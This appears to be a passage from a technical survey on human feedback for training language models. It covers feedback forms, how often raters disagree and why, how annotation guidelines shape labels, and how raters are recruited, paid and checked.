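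Writers may also anchor on the draft they are editing. Someone who edits answer B will probably finish with a corrected version of B, even if they would have written one short sentence on a blank page. The choice formula leaves out the effort of moving away from the draft, so it overstates how much the writer liked the words they left alone. The experiment by Misra and colleagues shows how such partial edits can affect imitation, but its partial users were programs told to ignore some of their preferences, so it doesn't measure how strongly real writers anchor.

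### Training on several forms together

Kaufmann and colleagues describe several ways to combine forms of feedback. Developers can convert all feedback to one form, for instance by inferring preferences from demonstrations. They can link the forms through shared values, as in the choice model. They can also use each form for a different purpose, such as one to teach the goal and another to set safety limits.

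*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* reports one of the broadest comparisons, covering six forms of feedback and ten simulated tasks. Six tasks involved making a simulated body walk, run or swim, one involved a robot arm, and three involved driving. Software, not people, generated all the feedback, using each task's true score and programs that already performed the task well.

| Form | How the software produced it |
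|---|---|
| Rating | Converted the true score of a short recording to a mark from 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | Picked the recording with the higher true score and left out near ties |
| Demonstration | Recorded an expert program, then treated the recording as better than random behaviour |
| Correction | Had an expert program redo a recording, and kept the new version if it scored higher |
| Description | Grouped similar situations and actions, and gave each group its average true score |
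| Descriptive preference | Picked the better of two such groups |

For each kind of feedback, the researchers trained a reward model on about 10,000 pieces, then trained an agent on the model's scores. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally did best, though demonstrations worked better on the swimming task. Other forms matched or beat comparisons on several tasks. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, reward models trained on descriptions held up better than those trained on ratings or comparisons. Comparisons did relatively well when feedback was scarce.

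These results challenge the idea that comparisons are always best, but the ranking may not hold when people give the feedback. Each description gave the exact average score for one of 10,000 groups of similar situations, which no rater could supply. The researchers also added a comparable amount of noise to every form of feedback, while Ghosal and colleagues expect the amount to differ between forms.

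Combining the forms of feedback had mixed results. The researchers averaged the scores from all six reward models, and in another version gave more weight to scores with less uncertainty. On a running task, the combination matched the best single form. On a walking task, it did no better than the average single form, and sometimes worse. In a smaller preliminary experiment on running, every pair of forms that excluded corrections did better than either form alone. Corrections were the weakest form in that experiment, and including them made the combinations worse.

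Averaging separate reward models is crude because a poor model still affects the result. *MAVRL* (2026) describes a method that trains one reward model on all the forms of feedback at once, using a separate probability formula for each, so nobody has to set their weights by hand. The paper reports that this recovers the true goal better and produces more robust behaviour on a range of reinforcement learning benchmarks.

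## What do the surveys make of raters who disagree?

Most surveys treat disagreement between raters as noise, which clearer guidelines or simpler questions should reduce. Others treat it as information about how people differ, and some argue that no single reward model can represent everyone. Experiments since 2024 partly support the second view. Raters often disagree because their tastes differ or the question was vague, but there is less evidence about how developers should handle it.

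### How often raters agree

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, as Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022. Two raters who tossed coins would agree on half of them, so researchers often report kappa, which removes the part that luck explains:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

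With two options and 50% chance agreement, 73% gives a kappa of 0.23 / 0.5 = 0.46.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied individual raters' labels from two data sets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, for which only combined labels had previously been published. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, marking either a tie or a slight or significant preference. For HelpSteer2, the researchers used the difference between a rater's scores for the two answers as that rater's preference.

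For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness.

| Data | What raters did | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Ranked answers | About 73% of pairs |
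| MultiPref (2024) | Compared answers | Weighted kappa of 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | Scored answers, from which researchers derived preferences | Weighted kappa of 0.39 |
| Ali and colleagues (2025) | Rated toxicity | Alpha of 0.33 to 0.44 within social groups |

The measures differ, so the rows don't show which raters were best. The HelpSteer2 figure is much lower than the 0.71 its creators measured for helpfulness before dropping the most disputed prompts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues put those prompts back, and a difference between two ratings contains the noise of both.

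Raw rates of disagreement can overstate how much raters disagree. Ali and colleagues found that ratings of the same answer differed in 85.3% of cases, but they counted a 4 and a 5 as different. If three people chose marks out of five at random, at least two of their marks would differ 96% of the time.

### What an agreement rate can hide

An agreement rate of 73% can arise in at least two very different situations. In one, every pair has a better answer, and each rater picks it 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73). In the other, 46% of pairs are so clear that all raters agree, and on the rest they choose at random (0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73).

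Developers should respond differently depending on why raters disagree. If raters are making mistakes, more careful raters would help. If people like the answers equally, stricter guidelines could raise agreement only by giving raters a rule for choosing between them.

Two votes per pair can't distinguish the situations, but five can, as this calculation shows.

| How five raters split | Each rater is right 84% of the time | 46% of pairs are clear, the rest are coin tosses |
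|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 42% of pairs | 49% of pairs |
| 4 to 1 | 40% | 17% |
| 3 to 2 | 18% | 34% |

Occasional mistakes by raters tend to produce votes with a lone dissenter, while pairs with no better answer tend to produce close votes, so the split can suggest why raters disagree. A data set with one rater per comparison, as InstructGPT's mostly was, can't provide this evidence.

### What happens to a three-to-two vote

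Suppose someone has corrected answer B about the boiled egg to say six minutes. Five raters now choose between a short answer, A, and a long, friendly one, B, and three of them prefer A.

When raters disagree, developers usually combine their votes into one label. If three of five raters prefer response A to response B, a majority vote records only that A won, as it would if all five had preferred A. Training on this pair alone would keep widening the gap between the two responses' scores. If developers keep all five votes, the gap settles at log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, where A has a 60% chance of winning.

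Training a reward model on many pairs reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If 60% of people prefer the short answer on pairs like this one, a majority of five raters will prefer it on about 68% of the pairs. The reward gap will then be about 0.77, nearly twice what it should be. With 25 raters, that share rises to about 85% and the gap to 1.7. Adding raters to a majority vote therefore helps when one answer is correct but exaggerates the preference when the choice is a matter of taste.

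### Noise, information or a value in itself

The surveys organised around feedback formats or training mostly treat disagreement as a measurement problem. *Bridging the Gap* lists subjectivity and variance among the drawbacks of numerical scores, and Kaufmann and colleagues favour comparisons partly for their consistency. Similarly, the choice model that Jeon and colleagues proposed uses a noise parameter to explain an unexpected choice as a mistake by someone whose values are fixed.

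Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers for *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* and criticise the field for often assuming that people's preferences are stable, universal and objective. Researchers who aim for "high-quality" answers seldom ask whether people agree on what that means. The assumption predates large language models. In 2017, some translation researchers acknowledged that feedback was noisy but still tried to extract one preference from it. Kirk and colleagues also note that most comparison tasks don't let raters say that neither answer is good.

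Reducing disagreement is sometimes right. For one survey, two authors judged the same 70 papers for inclusion, agreed on 82% of them, then discussed and refined the criteria. They were free to decide what their survey covered, but raters who prefer different answers have no similar authority to decide what everyone else should want.

Uma and colleagues' 2021 survey, *Learning from Disagreement*, treats disagreement as information. It covers language and image tasks and, unusually for a survey, reports experiments comparing training methods. When a data set had many judgements per item from good raters, training on the spread of labels worked better than training on one combined label. With poorer data, a mixture of both kinds of label generally did best at predicting the accepted answer. The ranking of methods depended heavily on how researchers evaluated them.

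Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue in their short position paper, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, that preserving disagreement should be an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). They describe how language researchers first discarded disagreement as noise, then used it as a signal to improve their models. They distinguish errors, such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button, from "human label variation", meaning legitimate differences between people. They say better training and clearer interfaces can reduce errors, but developers shouldn't try to eliminate legitimate variation. They acknowledge that telling the two apart is still difficult in practice.

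This is a claim about values, so no experiment could show that it is false. The practical arguments for preserving disagreement need separate support. One is that combining votes hides the views of minorities. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists this as a limit of RLHF itself, because one reward function can't represent a diverse society.

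### Why raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues called a pair of answers "diverging" if raters disagreed about which was better, excluding pairs where everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. About 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's were diverging. These shares alone don't show that the disagreements were genuine. Four raters who each pick the better answer 84% of the time would disagree on half of all pairs through mistakes alone.

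Reading the pairs gives better evidence. The researchers studied 100 diverging pairs from each data set and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, then labelled 50 new pairs from each set. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
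| Format | Lists or headings in a description of hot pot styles | 20% | 32% |
| Vague request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other starts acting | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | How deeply to explain Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Wording of a refusal | Two ways to reject a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
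| Safety | Whether to list ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| The model's abilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in an answer | Invented facts or wrong mathematics | 14% | 24% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and a minority from mistakes. The table supports this, though the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and didn't ask the raters. When three of the researchers labelled the same pairs, their agreement on the full set of causes was moderate (a kappa of just under 0.6). A difference in length is easy to see, so researchers may name it as the cause when a rater overlooked something.

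The two data sets differ on safety because some of MultiPref's prompts came from a collection designed to provoke harmful answers. If a survey gives one typical agreement rate for human feedback, readers can't see how much such rates depend on what people were asked to judge.

### What reward models do with split votes

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then tested whether reward models' scores reflect disagreement among raters. Ideally, a model would give both answers similar scores when raters disagreed. For one model trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, the average gap between the two scores was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie.

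The researchers describe the reward models' predictions for diverging pairs as similar to those for agreed preferences. That is too strong for this model, whose gap for diverging pairs is about halfway between those for agreed preferences and agreed ties. A second test, which measured how often a reward model ranked a randomly chosen, strongly divisive pair as more divisive than an agreed one, supports their claim better. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, where guessing would score 0.5.

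Training on every rater's label, instead of the majority's, made the Bradley–Terry model less confident overall, but it still couldn't pick out the divisive pairs. On MultiPref, the average probability it gave the preferred answer fell from 79% to 67% on pairs where raters agreed on a preference, and from 66% to 58% on pairs they agreed were ties.

One score per answer can't distinguish mild preferences from divided ones. If answer A scores 0.41 higher than answer B, every rater might lean slightly towards A, or 60% might strongly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B.

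The researchers' remedy gives each answer a distribution, with a mean μ for its typical score and a standard deviation σ for how much people's scores vary. The difference between two answers then has mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ allows for raters who mark similar answers alike. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one.

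Suppose that A and the corrected B both have a mean of 1, and ρ is 0. If both standard deviations are 0.25, the model predicts that 84% of raters will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If both are 1, it predicts that 28% will call a tie and 29% will have a significant preference, split evenly between the two answers. An ordinary reward model would give A a 50% chance of being preferred in both cases.

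On MultiPref, this method chose the preferred answer about as often as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model (66.4% against 66.3%). It was better at detecting divisive pairs, scoring 0.62 against 0.46, but it still ranked more than a third of such comparisons wrongly.

AI feedback doesn't avoid the problem. An AI judge named a winner on 74% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73% of the pairs where raters agreed. When raters were split between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A model trained on those judgements would probably learn the judge's position on a question people hadn't settled.

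### Do groups disagree, or individuals?

If disagreement mostly followed group lines, developers could train a reward model for each group. Ali and colleagues found that men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe changes in odds, which would make the differences in ratings smaller than they appear.

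People within the same group also disagreed. For toxicity, alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. The researchers also trained separate models on each group's feedback, and the models for paired groups differed by only about three to five percentage points on toxicity or emotional awareness.

A much larger survey found the same pattern between countries. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests, such as help with public speaking, and chose among a Llama model's default reply and three others that varied along a dimension of values, for example from traditional to secular. Preferences differed widely within every country,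 but their distributions were very similar across countries. The researchers suggest that the distributions were similar because the requests were everyday and non-political.

Twenty-one language models then gave ordinary answers to the same requests. Their English answers clustered around secular and self-expression values, in a region that contained only 41% of people's preference scores.

Two details make the survey's picture of diversity less certain. First, the main analysis leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer, because including it would have unbalanced the options. Americans chose that answer 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with 25% for random choice among four, so a single standard answer was quite popular. Second, each person's score is based on few choices, so some of the spread between individuals may be chance. A participant saw 20 requests, about 14 of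 them on the two main value dimensions, and an American who chose the default at the average rate would have only five or six choices left across both dimensions.

Sets of four answers sampled from one model in the usual way contained a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to write four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60%. If all the answers express similar values, raters can't disagree about values, and a high agreement rate may partly reflect the narrow choice they had.

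The researchers used this technique to build Community Alignment, a public data set of about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can see close votes, which single-rater data sets can't contain.

### When several answers are acceptable

Raters who pick different answers may not object to each other's choices. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. Either 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia formed, can be a reasonable answer. The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge each answer separately as acceptable or not. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts, and on 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority. The researchers argue that choosing a single best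 answer discards others that most people accept.

The 79% figure does not show that participants recognised several distinct, valid points of view. They accepted 65% of all the answers, and if each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The written reasons are better evidence of this, and the paper gives a few examples.

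A stronger argument against picking single winners is that two or more answers tied for the most support on 41% of the prompts, so a rule that needed one winner would have had to choose arbitrarily. Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, but one could in principle give tied answers equal scores. That would be harder to learn from forced choices, because every rater must name a winner even when both answers are fine.

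### Keeping disagreement or settling it

The easiest remedy is to keep every rater's label. Ali and colleagues compared this with four ways of combining ratings by training seven language models with DPO on each version of the data. The table shows the average change in toxicity after DPO, so more negative is better.

| Labels used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
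| Average of the ratings, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| The first rater's mark only | −0.146 |
| Only items on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But averaging, which also combines the ratings, did almost as well as keeping them all. Using all the ratings seems to have mattered, and the experiment gives little reason to think that keeping each person's view separate helped. The unanimous items were also a small part of the data, so a shortage of examples probably explains much of the last row.

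The test also applied one standard to everyone, with GPT-4o-mini scoring toxicity. Its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The experiment can show which labels best reduce toxicity as scored by GPT-4o-mini, but not whether the trained models served people with minority views any better.

Separate rewards for groups address that question more directly. One method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a model to do as well as possible for the worst-served group instead of for the average person. It requires developers to decide which groups count. Raters within Ali and colleagues' groups agreed little with each other, and countries in the Community Alignment survey were similar, which suggests that the obvious demographic categories would miss much of the variation. Learning individual preferences avoids the need for such categories but requires many judgements from each person.

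There are also good reasons for one shared standard. Some disagreements involve errors, and a model shouldn't present a wrong cooking time as one of several perspectives. A developer may also want a consistent policy on dangerous requests, such as refusing whenever some raters think an answer would be unsafe. Zhang, Wang and colleagues treat such policies as legitimate and advise removing divisive prompts from general tests of a model's ability. They object that current reward models and AI judges settle these questions without anyone having chosen a policy.

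Xu and colleagues suggest a compromise for cases that need a single decision. A system could act on one decision and record the other views and the reasons for them, as a court issues a binding majority ruling and publishes the dissenting opinions with it. The analogy works best for decisions that someone will review later. A chatbot user with an everyday question doesn't need to see the minority view on whether the answer was friendly.

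A more practical approach is to handle disagreement according to its cause. Combining votes makes sense for factual errors. For a vague request, the model can ask what the user meant or cover both readings, and for length or style it can follow the individual user's wishes. Developers can make these distinctions only if they have several judgements per item, which means labelling fewer items for the same money. A budget of 10,000 judgements covers 10,000 pairs once or 2,000 pairs five times. A sensible compromise is to collect repeated judgements on a sample of each kind of prompt, see where people genuinely differ, and use single raters for the rest.

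## What are raters told to do, and how far does it shape their answers?

Some developers ask raters a single question, such as which answer is more helpful, while others give them pages of rules. Detailed guidelines can change raters' answers a great deal. In a 2021 experiment, raters with full guidelines agreed with each other far more often than raters who followed their own views, while a one-sentence definition made no difference to agreement. But agreement produced by detailed guidelines reflects the opinions of whoever wrote them.

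Survey writers mostly advise that guidelines should be clear and cover hard cases, and they give the subject little space. Kaufmann and colleagues describe feedback by six attributes and Metz and colleagues by nine dimensions, but neither list includes the rater's instructions. In Fernandes and colleagues' formula, the feedback f depends only on the prompt x and the answers y. The same person can judge the same answers differently under different instructions, so a fuller version would be h(x, y₁, …, yₙ, g) = f, where g stands for the guidelines.

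### Four ways to instruct a rater

While contractors were producing training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers changed the guidelines to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They hadn't done this in training because they would have had to decide when a model should refuse a request, and the right level of caution varies between applications.

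The contractors therefore judged the finished model by a different standard from the one used to train it. The model usually did what users asked, even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size. One would expect this from the training guidelines, but the researchers didn't check by training a second model under the other priorities.

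When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, the evaluation guidelines told raters to normally prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. Raters were to choose the more helpful answer only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine. Under this rule, raters should prefer answer A about the boiled egg to answer B, because a cooking time that ruins the yolk is more than a slight error. In borderline cases, raters had to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

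Anthropic left much more to its raters. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two answers, or the more harmful one when their task was to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, reasoning that human feedback is most valuable where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. They also hoped that data from a diverse crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked data set. The crowd was less diverse than this suggests, since at one stage about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data.

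The researchers told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, and they agreed with the researchers on only about 63% of choices.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes 23 narrow written rules that DeepMind used for its chatbot Sparrow, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". A rater saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then marked whether it had. One reward model learned from these marks to estimate whether an answer follows a given rule. In a separate task, raters picked the best of several answers, and another reward model learned from their choices.

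Sparrow could write several candidate replies and give the user the one with the highest score:

score = exp(s) / (exp(s) + exp(m)) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Here s is the reply's preference score, m is the average preference score, and each r is the estimated chance that the reply follows one of the n rules. A reply with an average preference score that certainly follows every rule scores 0.5. A reply with a preference score one point above average that has only a 10% chance of following one of 23 rules, but certainly follows the rest, scores 0.73 × 0.1^(1/23), or 0.66, and so ranks higher. The exponent 1/n reduces the penalty for breaking any one rule, so a rule that raters applied strictly can have a mild effect on which reply the user sees.

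The rules still changed the trained model. Training on preferences alone made people like the model's answers more but also made it break more rules. Adding the rule scores reduced violations, and raters still preferred the model to the version without this training. When people tried to make the full system break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. It did no better than the starting model on five rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. The researchers had collected less data for these rules. They also suspected that many preference raters had never worked on the rule task and might unknowingly have picked answers that broke a rule.

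Zhang and colleagues built the Community Alignment data set to capture differences between people. In the survey that preceded it, participants simply chose the answer they preferred, in their local language. For the data set, the researchers balanced the raters by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. About 44% of the judgements include a written explanation, which can show the criteria a rater used when the guidelines don't supply any.

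### Collecting views or enforcing a standard

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive guidelines, which ask for raters' own views, from prescriptive guidelines, which ask raters to apply one standard. They argue that developers should choose between the two before collecting data, because each has different uses.

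Researchers can use descriptive data, like survey results, to see which items divide people, to model different groups' opinions, or to estimate how many users would accept a model's decision. Descriptive data are poorly suited to training a model to behave in one specified way, which calls for prescriptive data. A social media company, for example, needs labels that follow its own moderation policy, whatever the raters think of it. But researchers can learn little from such labels about what the raters believe.

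If raters are supposed to be applying one standard, a split vote shows that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and developers can fix either. If raters are giving their own views, a split may be a difference of opinion, so a low agreement rate doesn't show that the data are bad.

Röttger and colleagues warn against mixing raters' own views with a set standard unintentionally, because the resulting data neither captures people's views nor encodes a consistent standard. Some of the best-known data for chatbots look like such mixtures. InstructGPT's evaluation guidelines set out a standard but ended with the question of which answer the rater would rather receive. In a separate toxicity test, the middle rating was for text that "could be considered toxic by some people", so raters also had to guess at other people's views. Anthropic collected crowdworkers' own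 intuitions, then fitted reward models that give each answer a single score, as if everyone had applied the same standard.

Collecting representative opinions is expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that it takes dozens of raters per item, if not hundreds. Even the repeatedly judged prompts in Community Alignment may have only ten raters each. If 60% of a population prefers one answer, the share in a random sample of ten people would typically be off by about 15 percentage points. Ten raters can therefore show that people disagree, but they are too few to measure the split accurately.

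### Do guidelines change the answers?

To test the distinction, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 crowdworkers to three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, but with different instructions. The table gives the average agreement rate and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Question | Guidance | Agreement rate | Kappa |
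|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Follow your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The group with the short definition disagreed about as much as the group giving its own opinions, and largely about the same posts. Raters given the short definition probably relied on their own views, although the question asked for an objective judgement. This matters for chatbots because raters asked to choose the "more helpful" answer, with no explanation of the term, get even less guidance than the short definition gave.

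The two measures in the table imply that the rarer label made up about 17% of labels in the group with detailed guidelines and about 20% in the other groups, so the high agreement didn't come from raters giving almost every item the same label. The guidelines seem to have made raters agree on which posts should get the rarer label.

The effect may be a different size on other tasks. The researchers chose posts on which earlier raters had split two to one, so there was more disagreement to remove than usual. Judging one tweet against a definition is also simpler than weighing the accuracy, tone and length of two answers. In later chatbot data, agreement on HelpSteer2's ratings also rose after its researchers clarified the instructions, but they had tightened their checks as well, so the instructions may not explain the whole rise.

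The examples in guidelines can shape answers too. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 data sets of questions that crowdworkers wrote for testing language models. On average, 73% of the examples in the crowdworkers' instructions shared one pattern of wording, and about 61% of the questions they wrote followed the same pattern. For a task about how long events last, all three examples began with "how long", and so did 88% of the test questions.

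Some of this could come from the task, since "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. To check, the researchers asked ten graduate students to write questions from instructions with and without examples. "How long" questions rose from 38% without examples to 68% with them. In another task, where readers have to work out whom a passage refers to, "What is the name" questions rose from 8% to 32%. So the examples strengthened an existing habit.

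The pattern also affected models trained on the questions. When a smaller model learned only from questions that followed the pattern, it averaged 56 out of 100 on similar questions and 42 on the rest. A larger model scored 55 and 50. Training on all the questions narrowed the gap to 4 points for the smaller model and about 1 point for the larger one. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the less common questions are harder.

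The study concerns what people write, not how they choose between answers, so its closest parallels in human feedback are demonstrations and the prompts that contractors invent. If a guideline shows three model answers with bullet points, demonstrations may well use them too. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each rater a different random sample from a varied pool of examples. Adding examples may not help, because the data sets in which crowdworkers exaggerated the pattern in their examples had relatively many.

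### When the guidelines leave out the criteria

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, argue that many instructions for comparing answers don't specify the criteria clearly enough. When the raters are experts, researchers often think they shouldn't tell them what to consider, and leave the reward model to infer the criteria from the experts' choices. Hou and colleagues tried to recover some of those criteria afterwards for citations in answers to scientific questions, a feature that guidelines could easily cover.

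They analysed 12,249 comparisons from the SciArena data set, judged by 102 researchers, and 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, judged by people who had or were studying for PhDs. They extended the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate how each feature of an answer changed its chance of winning, with the other features held constant. One feature was the diversity of citations, measured in bits. An answer that cites one source four times has a diversity of 0 bits, and one that cites four sources once each has 2 bits.

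| Feature, increased by one standard deviation | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of citations | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| Number of citations | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | not measured | −10.1 points |
| Length of the answer | −1.2 points (not significant) | +21.4 points |

In both data sets, people preferred answers with more varied sources but fewer citations. The effect of length differed sharply between the two, and the researchers suggest this was because the judges, procedures and answers were different. A developer who trained on both would be combining judgments from two groups that seem to have had different ideas of a good answer, and the guidelines would not show which idea was intended.

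Hou and colleagues didn't vary the guidelines, so their correlations can't show that clearer instructions would have changed the choices. They recommend giving raters tools that display the cited passage and a rubric (a list of criteria to judge by) for citations.

They did vary the instructions for AI judges, adding a sentence meant to stop four models from favouring long answers. At least 97% of each model's choices stayed the same, although three of the four had favoured longer answers on ResearchQA. Brief instructions may have as little effect on AI feedback as the one-sentence definition of hate speech had on people's.

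### What detailed rules cost

In the earlier example of the corrected answer B, three of five raters preferred the short answer A and two preferred the long, friendly B. Suppose the developer adds a guideline that the shorter answer should win when both are correct, and all five raters now choose A. The share of rater pairs that agree rises from 40% to 100%, and the reward model learns a strong preference for short answers, even though two of the five raters would still rather receive B.

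A developer can be right to give raters a rule. The developer may want a concise chatbot, and a written rule at least lets outsiders see the choice and object to it, as Röttger and colleagues note. Leaving "helpful" undefined is also a choice, because it lets whichever raters the developer hires decide what the word means. The harm comes from presenting labels that follow a rule as evidence of what people prefer.

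If human feedback is most useful for judgements that are hard to formalise, as Anthropic's researchers argued, then raters also add less as guidelines become more complete. But complete guidelines are rare. Röttger and colleagues point out that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and Sparrow's raters sometimes disagreed about whether an answer had broken a one-sentence rule.

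One compromise, used for Sparrow, is to ask raters separate questions. Some are about whether an answer breaks written rules for what the model must never do, and others let raters choose the answer they prefer on everything else. Raters who give preferences should also know the rules, so that they don't reward answers that break them.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) says that raters usually don't record which guideline they applied, and proposes storing the relevant guidelines with every label. A developer that later changed its rule on short answers could then find and replace only the labels that depended on it. In a project like InstructGPT, where the instructions changed along the way, the developer could also find the labels that raters gave under an older version.

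## Who are the raters, and how is the quality of their work checked?

Most raters are freelancers or contractors whom developers hire through online platforms and labelling companies. Developers usually check raters by how often their judgements match those of the developers or a trusted group. This catches careless raters, but not mistakes that nearly everyone makes, such as missing an error near the end of a long answer.

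### Recruiting and screening

*Bridging the Gap* lists five choices developers make when collecting feedback: how expert the raters should be, how long to work with them, which demographic groups to include, which platform to use (such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, Upwork or Scale AI), and whether to ask for judgements or infer them from what users do online. Fernandes and colleagues suggest long partnerships with experts for high-stakes, specialised work. For general preferences they suggest a diverse group, because the people who are easiest to recruit may not share the preferences of the wider population.

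Chaudhari and colleagues concentrate on screening. Developers first look for raters with the skills the task requires, such as native proficiency in both languages for translation, and then keep those who agree with each other and with experts. Menick and colleagues built a group of "super-raters" who agreed closely with experts, and expanded it step by step. Some developers also stay in close contact with raters, as Anthropic did through Slack groups for discussing bugs and difficult cases.

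According to the same review, developers generally require a minimum level of education, ranging from a high-school diploma for OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries to a master's degree for Anthropic's raters. The high-school minimum looks like a misreading. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI hired and trained raters but states no minimum. It reports a voluntary survey of 21 raters, all of whom had at least finished high school and about 85% of whom had a university degree. The other minimums also need checking against the original papers.

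Of those 21 raters, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports on the raters for two later projects. About half of InstructGPT's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were aged 25 to 34. Of Anthropic's raters, 68% were white.

Screening raters for agreement can make them less diverse. Casper and colleagues note that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF. The cause is unclear, but OpenAI had selected raters partly for agreement with its researchers, which would tend to filter out people with other views. This loss of diversity matters most when the developer wants to know what people prefer, because someone who likes the friendlier answer could fail the screening.

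### Pay and working conditions

Fernandes and colleagues cite a *TIME* report about raters who earned two dollars an hour or less for reviewing and labelling toxic content for model training. They also cite crowdsourcing researchers who warn that inadequate pay can be a form of exploitation, especially in poorer regions.

The work can also harm raters. In 2021, Steiger and colleagues surveyed research on content moderators and found harms ranging from slight discomfort to lasting psychological damage. Fernandes and colleagues think that the content in most feedback work is less toxic and that there is less of it. But Shmueli and colleagues argued in 2021 that judging toxicity, or writing text in response to open-ended prompts, can carry more than the "minimal risk" that exempts a study from ethical review in the United States. They encourage academic researchers to apply for review.

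How raters are paid also affects the quality of their feedback. Casper and colleagues point out that developers often pay per item, which rewards raters for hurrying. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour instead, though raters still had to meet a minimum speed to stay on the project.

### The summarisers that learned to copy

Surveys often illustrate the effect of bad feedback with *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which trained a version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. In each of the 60,000 judgements used for training, a rater picked the best of four summaries. The trained models mostly copied, reproducing whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters still preferred these summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles.

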